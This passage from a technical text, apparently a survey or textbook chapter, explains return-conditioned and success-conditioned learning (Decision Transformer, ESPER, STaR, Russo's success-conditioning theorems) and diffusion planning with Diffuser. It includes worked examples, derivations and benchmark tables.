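| RAP-WAM, two versions | 42 simulated RoboDojo tasks | 12.9% and 15.6% |

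The two rows for RAP-WAM show that the rates depend at least as much on the test as on the system. Even on the kitchen tasks, UWM learned from 1,000 demonstrations per task, while UVA and Cosmos Policy learned from 50.

### Where the planning happens

DreamZero's video prediction largely serves as its planner. The model doesn't compare alternative actions before the robot moves, and Ye and colleagues contrast it with ordinary world models, which need a separate search to produce a plan. Most of its failures began with a bad video prediction, which the robot then carried out accurately.

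The video part predicts what the robot would probably do next under a given instruction. It takes no action as input, so it is not a world model in the narrow sense. Its predictions are based on recordings of people operating robots to do useful tasks, and those people had already worked out how to do them. The model combines their solutions and adapts them to new scenes, and the instruction selects among them much as a goal does in relabelled imitation.

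In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested whether the network needs the predicted video to choose actions well. They compared two versions of one system. Both learned to predict video during training, but only one used a predicted future when acting. On familiar tasks they did almost equally well, succeeding 97.8 and 96.9 per cent of the time. When the researchers changed the camera angle, lighting or layout, among other things, the version with a predicted future succeeded 67.7 per cent of the time and the other 53.8 per cent. The gap was widest on new tasks for which the models had seen video but no actions, where the version with a predicted future succeeded 69.9 per cent of the time and the other 5.9 per cent. This suggests that planning can take place entirely during training for familiar tasks, but that on new tasks the robot needs a prediction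 of the future to use what the video part has learned.

A predicted video can be useful before it is finished. A video generator starts from random noise and removes it in steps. Zhou and colleagues found that one pass through the network, with the future frames still pure noise, gave almost all of the benefit. Nine more passes added at most 1.8 percentage points. Most of the useful planning therefore seems to happen in the network's internal calculations before there is any picture. Such a plan is harder to inspect than UniPi's, which a person could watch before the robot moved. DreamZero's progress on clearing a table fell from 83 to 52 per cent when its designers cut it from four steps to one. However, that change also cut the steps for producing actions, and retraining for noisy video brought progress back to 74 per cent. Zhou and colleagues tested only one size of video model, without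 large-scale training on robot data, so larger systems may differ.

*Cosmos Policy* can add an explicit search. Its network proposes actions when given only the current state and predicts what follows when given a state and an action, so it can serve as either a policy or a world model. To plan, the system proposes several actions, predicts the result of each, and carries out the one with the highest estimated value.

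At first its world model was too optimistic about luck for search, because nearly all the demonstrations it had learned from were successful. It could fail to predict that the robot would lose its grip on the slider of a plastic bag. The researchers retrained it on 648 recorded attempts, including failures, and it predicted such slips more accurately. Searching with the retrained model raised the average score on two difficult tasks by 12.5 points, though *Cosmos Policy* reports that each decision took about five seconds.

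## Decision Transformer and acting from a target return

Relabelled imitation treats the place a robot reached as the place it was trying to reach. An engineer can do the same with rewards, by adding up those in a recorded attempt and treating the total as the requested return. A model trained on such records predicts what an agent does on the way to a given return, so a user who wants good behaviour asks for a high return.

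Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 2019 under the name *upside-down reinforcement learning*. It predicts an action from a desired reward, the reverse of value learning, which predicts the reward from an action. The early versions kept collecting new experience as they learned. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) applied the idea to *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent must learn from a fixed set of records, and used a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models such as GPT.

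### How the model acts

Decision Transformer represents each trajectory as a sequence of three repeating items:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

R_t is the *return-to-go*, the sum of the rewards from step t to the end. The transformer reads a fixed number of recent steps and learns to predict each action from the items before it. With unlimited data, it learns the same formula as relabelled imitation, with a return in place of a destination:

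π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) × p(R | s, a) / p(R | s)

Here s stands for everything in the model's context, including earlier steps. The model doesn't have to predict the next state, and Chen and colleagues found no improvement when they added that task.

During training, the returns-to-go come from the records. At test time the future is unknown, so the user supplies the first target and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. Suppose a courier's records contain two kinds of trip from a depot to an office, both over the same bridge. On one, the courier takes the river road (10 minutes) and then the high street (40 minutes). On the other, the courier takes the hill road (30 minutes) and then the market lane (25 minutes). The reward is minus the number of minutes, so the returns are −50 and −55. If the user asks for −50, the episode goes as follows:

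| Place | Target return | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | −50 | River road | −10 |
| Bridge | −40 | High street | −40 |
| Office | 0 | | |

At the depot, only trips by the river road have a return of −50. That road takes 10 minutes, so the new target is −50 − (−10) = −40. At the bridge, a return-to-go of −40 is always followed by the high street, so the model takes the high street and gets the total return of −50 that the user asked for. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) points out that the model needs only the latest target, and that feeding it all the earlier ones harms performance.

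Earlier states and actions are more useful. When Chen and colleagues gave the model only the current step in the Atari game Pong, its score fell from 106 to 2.5, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score. They suspect that the history helps the model identify which of several policies produced the data.

*Trajectory Transformer*, which Michael Janner and colleagues published at about the same time, predicts states and rewards as well as actions. It sorts every number into one of a fixed set of bins, so that a trajectory becomes a string of symbols. It plans by beam search, as Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. This search extends several partial trajectories at once and keeps only the few most promising at each step. Trajectory Transformer therefore combines a world model with a separate search, whereas a user of Decision Transformer only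 chooses a target return. Because the search compares whole predicted trajectories, including their chance events, it can also favour lucky ones.

### Benchmark results in 2021 and now

In 2021, Decision Transformer did about as well as the best offline methods that learn values. The main comparison was with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which deliberately gives low estimates to actions that are poorly represented in the data. On nine datasets of simulated walking and running, where 100 is an expert's score, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, CQL 63.9 and plain imitation 46.4. On four Atari games, Decision Transformer beat CQL at Breakout and Seaquest but did slightly worse at Pong and much worse at Qbert.

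Decision Transformer's advantage was clearest when rewards came late. In one task, the agent had to pick up a key in the first room, cross a second room, and open a door in a third for the only reward. After training on 10,000 random trajectories, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time and CQL 13.3 per cent. But the simpler method of imitating only the successful trajectories did equally well, at 95.1 per cent. On eight of the movement datasets, imitating the best 10 per cent of the data scored 56.7 on average and Decision Transformer 56.1. With plentiful data, asking for a high return worked much like filtering out the bad attempts. On Atari, where data were scarce, Decision Transformer usually did better than filtering, probably because it could also learn from poor attempts.

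Decision Transformer is no longer among the best methods. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, compare it with implicit Q-learning (IQL), a later value-based method, and with hybrids that add a learned value function to a return-conditioned model:

| Method | What it uses | Total over nine movement datasets | Score in a medium-sized maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | Target return | 685 | 4.3 |
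| IQL | Values | 689 | 71.2 |
| QCS | Both | 812 | 81.6 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | Both | 857 | 85.6 |

The total of 685 includes a score of 79.4 on one dataset where Chen and colleagues reported 66.6. Using their figure would lower the total to about 673. With either total, return conditioning is close to IQL at walking and running but fails almost completely in the maze. Researchers are still extending the design. For example, *Decision Titan* (2026) adds a long-term memory that keeps learning at test time.

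### Returns that depend on luck

In the two-action example, a target of 1 gives the best policy, because only the safe action returns exactly 1. With a target of 5, the agent always gambles and gets an average return of −0.4. Setting the target to the highest return in the data therefore gives the worst policy, because of the same optimism about luck that affects optimality variables.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built a gambling task in which even a sensible target fails. The data contain three actions in equal numbers. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time and otherwise loses 6, for an average of −2.5. The third is a worse gamble that never pays exactly 1. Out of 300 trajectories, about 100 earn 1 safely and 50 earn 1 by gambling. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is

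⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17

More data would not help, because the model has already learned the right proportions. The trajectories that earned 1 contain no evidence that the gamble often loses.

Paster and colleagues prove exactly when this problem arises. Call a goal reliably achievable if a policy conditioned on it reaches it every time. This is so if and only if conditioning on the goal leaves the environment's dynamics unchanged:

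p(next state | history, goal reached) = p(next state | history)

The next state here includes any payoff. The theorem assumes that the goal occurs in the data, and that the policy sees the whole history and has learned the conditional action probabilities exactly. An early draft claimed the result for policies that see only the current state, but other researchers found a counterexample.

To prove this, suppose the equation holds. Running the policy in the real environment then reproduces the distribution of successful trajectories, so every run succeeds. Conversely, if every run succeeds, conditioning on success discards no trajectories, so it can't change the dynamics. In the gambling task, conditioning on a return of 1 raises the second action's probability of returning 1 from one half to 1, so the model can't reliably achieve that return.

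Levine's remedy for optimism about luck was to hold the dynamics fixed during inference. Paster and colleagues instead change the goal. Their method, ESPER, has three steps:

1. A neural network sorts the trajectories into clusters. Its training favours clusters that help to predict the agent's actions, and penalizes clusters that help a second network to predict the next state.
2. Another network estimates the average return in each cluster.
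3. A policy trains in the same way as Decision Transformer, but with these averages in place of the returns that the trajectories actually earned.

The penalty in the first step stops the network from putting winning and losing gambles in different clusters. In the gambling task, the ideal clusters correspond to the three actions, with average returns of 1, −2.5 and −5. Only the safe action is now labeled 1, so a target return of 1 produces that action every time.

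Paster and colleagues also tested ESPER on two harder games. One was Connect Four against an opponent that played perfectly except for a 20 per cent chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half the data came from a strong player and half from one that always played in that column. The other was a shortened version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, in which new tiles appear at random and the agent earns 1 for making a 128 tile. The best possible average return is 1 in the gambling task and at most 1 in the two games.

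| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The figure of 0.80 for Connect Four is doubtful, because elsewhere the paper says that return conditioning could not earn more than 0.2 in that game, and a version with a simpler network earned 0.24. CQL solved the gambling task because it averages over outcomes when it estimates an action's value. On 2048, increasing the data twentyfold to 5 million steps did not improve return conditioning.

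ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the dynamics during training, so it is less simple than methods that only learn to predict actions. Its clustering also uses two networks with opposing objectives, which makes the results sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

An opponent's mistakes can mislead a return-conditioned model in the same way as luck. Tang, Cheng and Kumar (2025), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling*, give an example in which two actions always give a return of 8. If the opponent responds well, a third action leads to a position worth 5 with probability 0.9 and to one worth 15 with probability 0.1. Its worst-case expected value is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6, but an earlier method that ignored the probabilities could value it at 15. Tang and colleagues train the transformer on worst-case expected values instead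 of the recorded returns. This gave the best worst-case results on average across five small artificial games, but they haven't shown that it works on larger ones.

### Conditions for finding the best policy

A user of return conditioning needs to know when a target will produce the return it names. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give three conditions:

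- From every starting state, the requested return occurs in the data with probability at least α.
- The environment is nearly deterministic, so that at each step the reward or next state differs from the usual one with probability at most ε.
- The target falls by exactly the reward received at each step.

If an episode lasts H steps and each reward is between 0 and 1, then with unlimited data

requested return − expected return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

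When ε is zero, the policy earns the return the user requests, so asking for the best achievable return gives an optimal policy. The user has to know that return, and it has to occur in the data. Even a little randomness can make the guarantee disappear. With 10 steps, α = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10.2, which is more than the largest possible return.

The loss this bound allows can actually occur. Suppose one action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.99 but makes up only 1 per cent of the data, while another gives a return of 1 with probability 0.01 and makes up the other 99 per cent. As with the robot's push and flick, each action accounts for half of the successes, so a model conditioned on a return of 1 averages 0.5, whereas always choosing the better action would average 0.99. No other target helps, because the only other return in the data is 0.

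Even in deterministic environments, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a choice between two branches. On the better branch, the right action earns 1 each time, but only a tenth of the actions in the data are right. On the worse branch, the right action earns 0.5, and half the actions in the data are right. Any total that both branches can reach is more common on the worse one, so asking for it favours the worse branch. Only totals above H/2, where H is the number of steps, point to the better branch. With 20 steps, the data would need on the order of 10 billion trajectories to include one with such a total. A value-based method learns from single steps, so it needs only enough examples of each step.

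Return conditioning does better than value-based methods when the data are scarce but good. Decision Transformer beat those methods when trained on only 25 human demonstrations of a robotic hand manipulating a pen, but they matched it when trained on 5,000 expert trajectories.

### Combining parts of different trajectories

The courier's records contain enough information to plan a better trip, by the river road and then the market lane, which would take 35 minutes. A value-based method easily finds this trip by learning that the best return from the bridge is −25, adding the −10 for the river road, and preferring the total to the return for the hill road. But no recorded trip has a return of −35, so a return-conditioned model at the depot has no example of it to imitate. Combining parts of different trajectories is called *stitching*, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)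 calls the failure to do this the central limitation of return conditioning.

Even if the network chose the river road, Decision Transformer could still choose wrongly at the bridge. The target would then be −25, which points to the market lane, but in the records the high street always follows the river road. The history helps the model recognize a policy, but also makes it harder to switch to another. Brandfonbrener and colleagues saw this in a simple navigation task. Decision Transformer failed completely, while RvS, a simpler model that sees only the current state and the target, did almost as well as the value-based methods. But RvS was mostly following the usual behaviour in the data, which happened to lead the right way, and it also failed when the researchers added trajectories that led elsewhere.

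*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) lists several remedies, including Elastic Decision Transformer, which adjusts how much history the model sees, and QDT, which replaces the returns in the data with estimates from a value-based method. In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead set the target at each step to the highest return-to-go in the data for the current state, rather than subtracting rewards from an initial target. The courier's target is then −50 at the depot and −25 at the bridge, so the courier takes the river road and then the market lane.

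The method can miss a good first step that appears only in otherwise poor trajectories. If the hill road took 20 minutes, the highest return at the depot would be −45, and the courier would take the hill road and then the market lane. Liu and colleagues prove that looking more steps ahead can overcome this limitation. But their method doesn't protect against luck. In the two-action example, the highest return in the data is 5, so the agent would always gamble.

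On the nine movement datasets, RvS's total score was 524 with the best of three fixed targets and 602 with the new targets. Decision Transformer's total rose much less, from 673 to 688. In the medium-sized mazes, where stitching is essential, RvS still scored below 1 out of 100.

### Asking for more than the data contain

If no trajectory in the data has the requested return, the formula for the policy divides zero by zero. The model's behavior then depends on how the network generalizes. Chen and colleagues found that requesting a return higher than any in the data could still work in Seaquest, which they describe as extrapolation.

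Raising the target return can also make a model perform worse. Liu and colleagues set RvS's target to 70, 90 and 110 per cent of the way from a random policy's return to an expert's. When RvS was trained on data from a mediocre policy for making a simulated two-legged cheetah run, its score fell from 43 to 37 to 25 as the target rose. On walking data that included expert runs, its score rose from 65 to 69 to 106. So the best target depends on the data, and finding it usually means trying several in the real environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

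Some models hardly respond to the target. Yang and Zhang asked models for returns across the benchmark's whole range and measured how far the actual returns were from the targets. Decision Transformer's typical error was 21 points, on a scale where an expert scores 100. QCS had a higher total score but an error of 33 points, because its value function pushes it towards high-value actions whatever the target is.

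Yang and Zhang's method, Q-ALIGN DT, reduces the error to 9. It learns a value function Q alongside the policy and repeatedly changes the target by a random amount during training. The training loss penalizes the policy if a higher target leads to an action with a lower Q, or a lower target to one with a higher Q. In theory, a very high target then makes the agent choose the action with the highest Q, as in ordinary value maximization.

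The result depends on a good value function. In the mazes, where rewards are rare, Yang and Zhang had to train Q with IQL, the value-based method that scored 71.2 without a transformer.

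## What imitating successful attempts optimizes

Instead of asking a model for a high return, many engineers let it attempt a task many times and train it on the attempts that succeed. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) calls this *success conditioning* and proves that, if done exactly, it never lowers the chance of success. But an agent can succeed more often and still earn less if its designers define success badly, so the proof is consistent with the gambling examples, where conditioning on a good outcome reduced the average return.

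### Keeping the successes

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this method to teach a language model to reason. The model wrote an explanation and an answer for each question in a training set. The researchers kept the explanations that led to correct answers, fine-tuned (further trained) the original model on them, and repeated the process with the new model. On a test of common-sense questions, a 6-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.5 per cent, while a model 30 times larger, trained to answer without explanations, scored 73.0 per cent.

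The model learns nothing from problems it never solves, because it has no successful attempts to imitate. For these problems, Zelikman and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt, asked the model for an explanation leading to it, and removed the answer from the prompt before training.

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar loop to larger models on competition mathematics and programming. Training on the models' own correct solutions helped more than training on human-written solutions, but the gains shrank after a couple of rounds. Singh and colleagues didn't give the models the answers, because doing so in early tests produced many solutions with the right answer but wrong reasoning, which a filter that checks only the final answer would count as successes.

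Companies now routinely sample many answers from a language model and fine-tune it on the best ones, a method they call rejection sampling. Robotics researchers do the same with physical tasks. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), a robot model made 30 attempts at each simulated task, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy for each task on the successful attempts. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) groups this filtering with methods that give better actions more weight in training and methods that condition on a desired level of performance, as Decision Transformer does.

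Leaving out the failures also keeps training stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that training a model to make failures less likely can ruin the model, because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit. Imitating successes avoids this problem because a probability can't rise above 1.

### Three equal quantities

Suppose that each attempt either succeeds or fails, and let π₀ be the behaviour prior that produced the attempts. In this section Q(s, a) is the probability of success after action a in state s, and V(s) is its average over the prior's actions. The *advantage* A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much better than average an action is. By Bayes' rule, the success-conditioned policy is

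π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s) = π₀(a | s) × (1 + A(s, a) / V(s))

This is the formula behind relabelled imitation and Decision Transformer, with success in place of a destination or a return. Russo compares three quantities at each state:

- *Relative improvement* is the average advantage of the new policy's actions, divided by V. It is the fraction by which the chance of success rises if the agent uses the new policy for one step and then returns to the old one.
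- *Policy change* is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies, Σ π₀ × (π₊/π₀ − 1)². Like KL divergence, it measures how far a distribution has moved.
- *Action-influence* is the variance of Q over the prior's actions, divided by V². It is large when the old policy's random choices strongly affect whether the agent succeeds.

The policy change, the action-influence and the relative improvement are exactly equal. The formula for π₊ gives π₊/π₀ − 1 = A/V, so the policy change is Σ π₀ × (A/V)². This is also the action-influence, because A is Q minus its average. The relative improvement is Σ π₀ × (1 + A/V) × A/V, which reduces to Σ π₀ × (A/V)² because advantages average to zero under the old policy.

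An agent that follows the new policy at every step does at least this well, since its later choices improve too. The identity also lets an engineer estimate the improvement without making or grading new attempts, by comparing the two models' action probabilities in states from successful attempts held out of training. Russo leaves open how reliable this estimate is for large models in practice.

### The best step within a limit

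Russo's main theorem describes success conditioning as a *trust-region* method. Such methods look for the best policy within a limited distance of the old one, because they estimate the benefit of a change from the old policy's behaviour, and the estimate becomes unreliable further away. Let d(s) be the average number of visits to state s under the old policy, and d₊(s) the average among successful attempts only. Success conditioning solves this problem:

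maximize Σ d(s) × (average advantage of π at s)

subject to Σ d₊(s) × χ²(π ‖ π₀) ≤ Σ d₊(s) × action-influence(s)

To prove this, Russo uses the fact that d₊(s) equals d(s) × V(s) divided by the overall chance of success. Up to a constant factor, the first line is then the average of (π/π₀ − 1) × (A/V), with states weighted by d₊ and actions drawn from π₀. The limit requires that the average of (π/π₀ − 1)², taken the same way, be at most the average of (A/V)². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average product of two quantities is at most the product of their root-mean-square sizes, so no allowed policy can score above the average of (A/V)². The success-conditioned policy reaches that score because its π/π₀ − 1 equals A/V.

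The size of the limit depends on how much the old policy's choices mattered, and the engineer doesn't choose it. In Russo's example, an agent chooses at random between two slot machines, which succeed with probability 0.495 and 0.505. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of choosing them from 0.5 each to 0.495 and 0.505. This raises the success rate by 0.00005, from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always choosing the better machine would raise it by 0.005, so conditioning achieves 1 per cent of the possible improvement. Each machine's success rate is 1 per cent away from the average, so the action-influence is 0.01², or 0.0001, which equals the relative improvement in the success rate.

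The chi-squared limit restricts increases in rare actions more tightly than a KL limit does. If the old policy takes an action once in 10,000 times, the new policy can take it about 1 per cent of the time under a chi-squared limit of 1, and about 16 per cent under a KL limit of 1 nat. Success conditioning is therefore slow to promote a good action that the model has hardly ever tried.

### Choosing what counts as success

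Most tasks have rewards more varied than pass or fail. To handle these, Russo rescales the return to between 0 and 1, then labels each attempt a success with probability equal to the rescaled return. The chance of success then equals the average rescaled return.

In the two-action example, the success probability for a payoff r can be (r + 1)/6, so payoffs of 5, 1 and −1 succeed with probability 1, 1/3 and 0. The safe action then succeeds a third of the time and the gamble a tenth of the time. Starting from random choice, one round of conditioning on success picks the safe action with probability 0.77 and raises the average return from 0.30 to 0.68. The chance of success rises by 29 per cent, and the policy change and action-influence are both 0.29.

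Levine's optimality variable instead makes the success probability exponential in the reward. With exp(r − 5), the safe action succeeds 1.8 per cent of the time and the gamble 10.2 per cent. Repeating each version three times gives:

| Round | Linear: chance of success | Linear: probability of safe action | Linear: average return | Exponential: chance of success | Exponential: probability of safe action | Exponential: average return |
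|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 21.7% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 6.0% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 27.9% | 0.77 | 0.68 | 8.9% | 0.15 | −0.19 |
| 2 | 31.4% | 0.92 | 0.88 | 10.0% | 0.03 | −0.36 |
| 3 | 32.7% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 10.2% | 0.01 | −0.39 |

The chance of success rises in every round of both versions, as the theorem requires. In the exponential version the return still falls, because a higher chance of success there doesn't mean a higher return. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, give a similar counterexample to a published claim that such transformations leave the best policy unchanged. One action always pays 1, and another pays 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise. Replacing each reward r by 3^r changes their averages from 1 and 0.67 to 3 and 3.67, so the worse action now has the higher average.

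The theorem is also consistent with the finding of Eysenbach and colleagues that relabelled imitation can make an agent worse. Conditioning improves on the policy that produced the data. When attempts at different goals are pooled, that policy is an average over all the goals, so the improved policy can still be worse than the agent's own policy for a particular goal.

### Return thresholds

More commonly, an attempt counts as a success if its return passes a threshold. This can work better than Russo's faithful labels. With a threshold of 0 in the two-action example, the safe action always succeeds and the gamble succeeds a tenth of the time. After one round, the agent picks the safe action with probability 0.91 and its average return rises to 0.87, compared with 0.68 for the linear version. With a threshold of 2, only a winning gamble counts, so the agent always gambles and averages −0.4.

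Russo proves a formula for this trade-off. At any state,

gain with threshold / gain with faithful labels = √(influence with threshold / influence with faithful labels) × correlation

Both gains are single-step gains in the true objective. The square root compares how sharply the two definitions of success separate the actions, and the correlation measures how closely they match on which actions are better. A threshold of 0 gives a stronger signal and a correlation of 1, so the gain is 1.52 times as large. A threshold of 2 gives an even stronger signal, but the correlation is −1, so the ratio of the gains is −1.86.

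With more actions, agreement can fade gradually. In another of Russo's examples, an agent chooses at random among 100 slot machines. One reliably pays about 0.9, while the others average 0.5 and mostly pay close to 0 or 1. Conditioning with faithful labels raises the probability of choosing the reliable machine from 1 per cent to only 1.8 per cent. A threshold of 0.8 raises it to about 3 per cent, but a threshold of 0.99 lowers it to about 0.2 per cent, because the erratic machines pay almost 1 more often than the reliable one.

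### Luck that the agent cannot copy

Successful attempts usually have a higher average payoff than the policy that learns from them. In the linear version of the two-action example, the successful attempts average 1.92, whereas the agent that imitates them averages 0.68. Gambles make up 23 per cent of the successes, and all of them won. The imitator therefore gambles 23 per cent of the time, but it wins only a tenth of its gambles. In longer tasks, successful attempts can also pass through states that the agent reached by luck, and the imitator may seldom reach them again.

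This also explains why Levine's method with fixed dynamics does better with the same exponential definition of success. Imitation minimizes D(conditioned ‖ policy), which averages over the successful attempts, where nearly every gamble wins. Levine's method minimizes the reverse divergence, D(policy ‖ conditioned), so it averages over the attempts the agent would make, and most gambles in those attempts lose.

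In a deterministic environment, the same actions always have the same result, so if a fixed check decides which attempts succeed, one exact round of imitating the successful ones produces an agent that always succeeds. Writing text is such an environment, since each new word is added to the text so far. Yet Zelikman and colleagues and Singh and colleagues needed several rounds, and their models still made mistakes. A real network only approximates the success-conditioned policy, and it must also answer questions it has never practised on.

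Russo shows that if the network's total prediction loss on a successful attempt averages Δ nats above the minimum, its success rate differs from that of the exact policy by at most √(M × Δ/2). M is 1 in deterministic environments, so an excess loss of 0.02 nats could change the success rate by at most 10 percentage points. M can be larger when outcomes depend on chance, because the agent may often visit states that are rare among the successful attempts.

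### Repeating the recipe

When chance plays a part, one round doesn't maximize the success rate because conditioning gives each action a share in proportion to its chance of success. An action half as good as the best one keeps half as much weight, relative to its old probability. Repeating the recipe multiplies these factors. For a single decision with an average reward R(a) of at least zero, the policy after k rounds is

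π_k(a) ∝ π₀(a) × R(a)^k

As k grows, the probability of choosing the best action tends to 1, so repeated conditioning approaches maximization. In the linear version of the two-action example, each round multiplies the odds of choosing the safe action over the gamble by 3.3. In Russo's example with two slot machines, the factor is only 1.02, so the agent needs about 110 rounds to choose the better machine 90 per cent of the time.

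The method has a much older basis in *expectation-maximization*, a statistical technique for fitting a model to partly hidden data. It alternates between inferring the hidden part with the current model and refitting the model to the result. Here the hidden part is what the agent did on the way to success, so inferring it means conditioning on success, and refitting the model means imitating the successful attempts. *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1997) uses this correspondence to show when a learning rule Hinton proposed in 1989 is guaranteed to increase the average return, even if it changes the policy a lot at once. Singh and colleagues derive their training loop the same way, using an optimality variable.

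Štrupl and colleagues proved that the repeated update converges to the best policy if all rewards are positive and the first policy tries every action. They also warn that adding a constant to make rewards positive can slow learning. In the two-action example, (r + 10)/15 is also a faithful definition of success, but with it the first round raises the average return only from 0.30 to 0.35.

*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) weakened these conditions and bounded the number of rounds. For a single decision, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best result grows at most in proportion to log(1/ε). For longer tasks in which later rewards count for less, the bound grows as a power of 1/ε, and the power can be arbitrarily large. Standard planning algorithms need only about log(1/ε) steps even in those tasks. But they choose a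 single action in each state, so an agent following their plans would not learn how the other actions turn out. A success-conditioned agent keeps trying all the actions that can still succeed.

Repetition cannot introduce an action that the first policy never took, because the action's probability starts at zero and multiplying it leaves it at zero. Brun and Sun therefore prove convergence only to the best policy that uses the original actions. With a limited number of attempts, a model can also lose a good action that doesn't appear among its successes. *STaR* helps with this by giving the model hints, which lead it to successful explanations it would rarely have found unaided.

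An engineer can also collect new attempts after every small training step. Russo shows that each step then moves the policy in the same direction as REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that follows the steepest increase in the success rate. With many problems, the objective depends on how many successes the engineer keeps from each. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in 50 of 100 attempts and a hard one in 1 of 100. If the engineer keeps every success, the easy problem gets 50 times as much weight, and training raises the average success rate. If both problems get equal weight, training raises the average logarithm of the success rate, so an improvement from 1 to 2 per cent counts as much as one from 50 to 100 per cent.

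*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases a training method on the logarithm. On mathematics problems where a perfect checker picks out correct answers, repeated sampling was up to 20 times as efficient after this training as after training with GRPO, a widely used method. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) questions whether the logarithm has a rigorous justification when a problem has many correct answers. Choosing the logarithm means deciding how much hard problems should matter, which the success-conditioning theorem doesn't determine.

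## Diffuser and plans made by guided sampling

Success conditioning builds a goal into a model by training it again. With a *diffusion model*, the kind of network behind many image generators, an engineer can add the goal later, while the model is generating its output. In *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) trained a diffusion model called Diffuser to generate whole trajectories, and steered it towards high returns while it generated them. They wanted to make planning nearly the same as sampling from a predictor.

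### Learning to remove noise

Training a diffusion model starts by damaging the data. For each training example x, the program picks a noise level at random and computes

noisy x = √a × x + √(1 − a) × ε

where ε is Gaussian noise. The number a is close to 1 at the lowest noise level and close to 0 at the highest, where almost nothing of x remains. A network receives the noisy example and the noise level and learns to predict ε, with the squared error as its loss. Most diffusion planners take this loss from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). Predicting the noise amounts to estimating the original, since subtracting the noise and rescaling gives x.

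To generate something new, a sampler starts from pure noise and works down through the noise levels. At each level it moves part of the way towards the network's estimate of the original and adds a little fresh noise. It can't jump straight to the estimate, because the estimate may fall between the possible originals. Suppose cyclists pass a tree one metre to the left or one metre to the right equally often, so x is −1 or 1. When a is 0.5, a noisy value of 0.5 came from the right-hand path with probability 0.80. The best estimate of the original is then about 0.6, a position no cyclist takes. With small steps, the sample gradually moves towards one side and ends close to −1 or 1.

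The predicted noise also shows how to make a sample more probable, because it is proportional to the negative gradient of the log probability of the noisy data.

### Generating a trajectory and steering it

Diffuser represents a trajectory as a table with one column for each time step and rows for the state and action values. It denoises all the columns together because the first move toward a known destination depends on the destination as well as the starting state. In each denoising step, the network uses only neighbouring columns to correct each part of the plan, but over many steps these local corrections spread until the whole plan is consistent. This lets Diffuser combine parts of different trajectories. After training only on straight paths, it generated V-shaped ones by joining parts of two paths where they crossed.

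Without a goal, the samples resemble the recorded behaviour. To plan, Janner and colleagues use Levine's optimality variables, which means sampling from a distribution proportional to

p(τ) × exp(J(τ))

where p(τ) is the distribution the network has learned and J(τ) is the return. An ordinary denoising step draws each number from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². If J is nearly a straight line with slope g over the short distance the step covers, then exp(J) is proportional to exp(gx), and completing the square gives

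exp( −(x − μ)² / 2σ² ) × exp(gx) ∝ exp( −(x − μ − σ²g)² / 2σ² )

This is the same Gaussian with its mean moved by σ²g, so the sampler takes its usual step and adds a push in the direction that raises the return fastest. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) used such a push to generate images of a chosen class. It took the slope from an image classifier, so the method is known as *classifier guidance*. In Diffuser, the slope comes from a second network, which predicts the final return from a noisy trajectory. Multiplying the push by ω changes the target weight from exp(J) to exp(ωJ), which is the same as setting the temperature to 1/ω.

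A plan must also start from the agent's current state, so after each denoising step the program overwrites the first state in the table with the current one. Later denoising steps adjust the other columns to fit. If the task is to reach a place, the program also overwrites the last state with the goal, and the network fills in a route. Image editors call this *inpainting*. This kind of task needs no return estimator, because the success event is that the trajectory ends at the goal.

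The agent usually carries out only the first action, observes the new state and plans again, so errors in the later part of a plan matter less. Generating a new plan from scratch at every step is slow. Janner and colleagues found they could instead add a little noise to the previous plan and denoise it. On a simulated walking task, this took a tenth of the denoising steps and lost little performance.

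### Results in 2022

| Test | Diffuser | Best other learned method |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, fixed goal | 119.5 | 47.0 (IQL) |
| Maze, new goal each episode | 129.4 | 16.9 (IQL) |
| Block stacking | 54.4 | 8.1 (CQL) |
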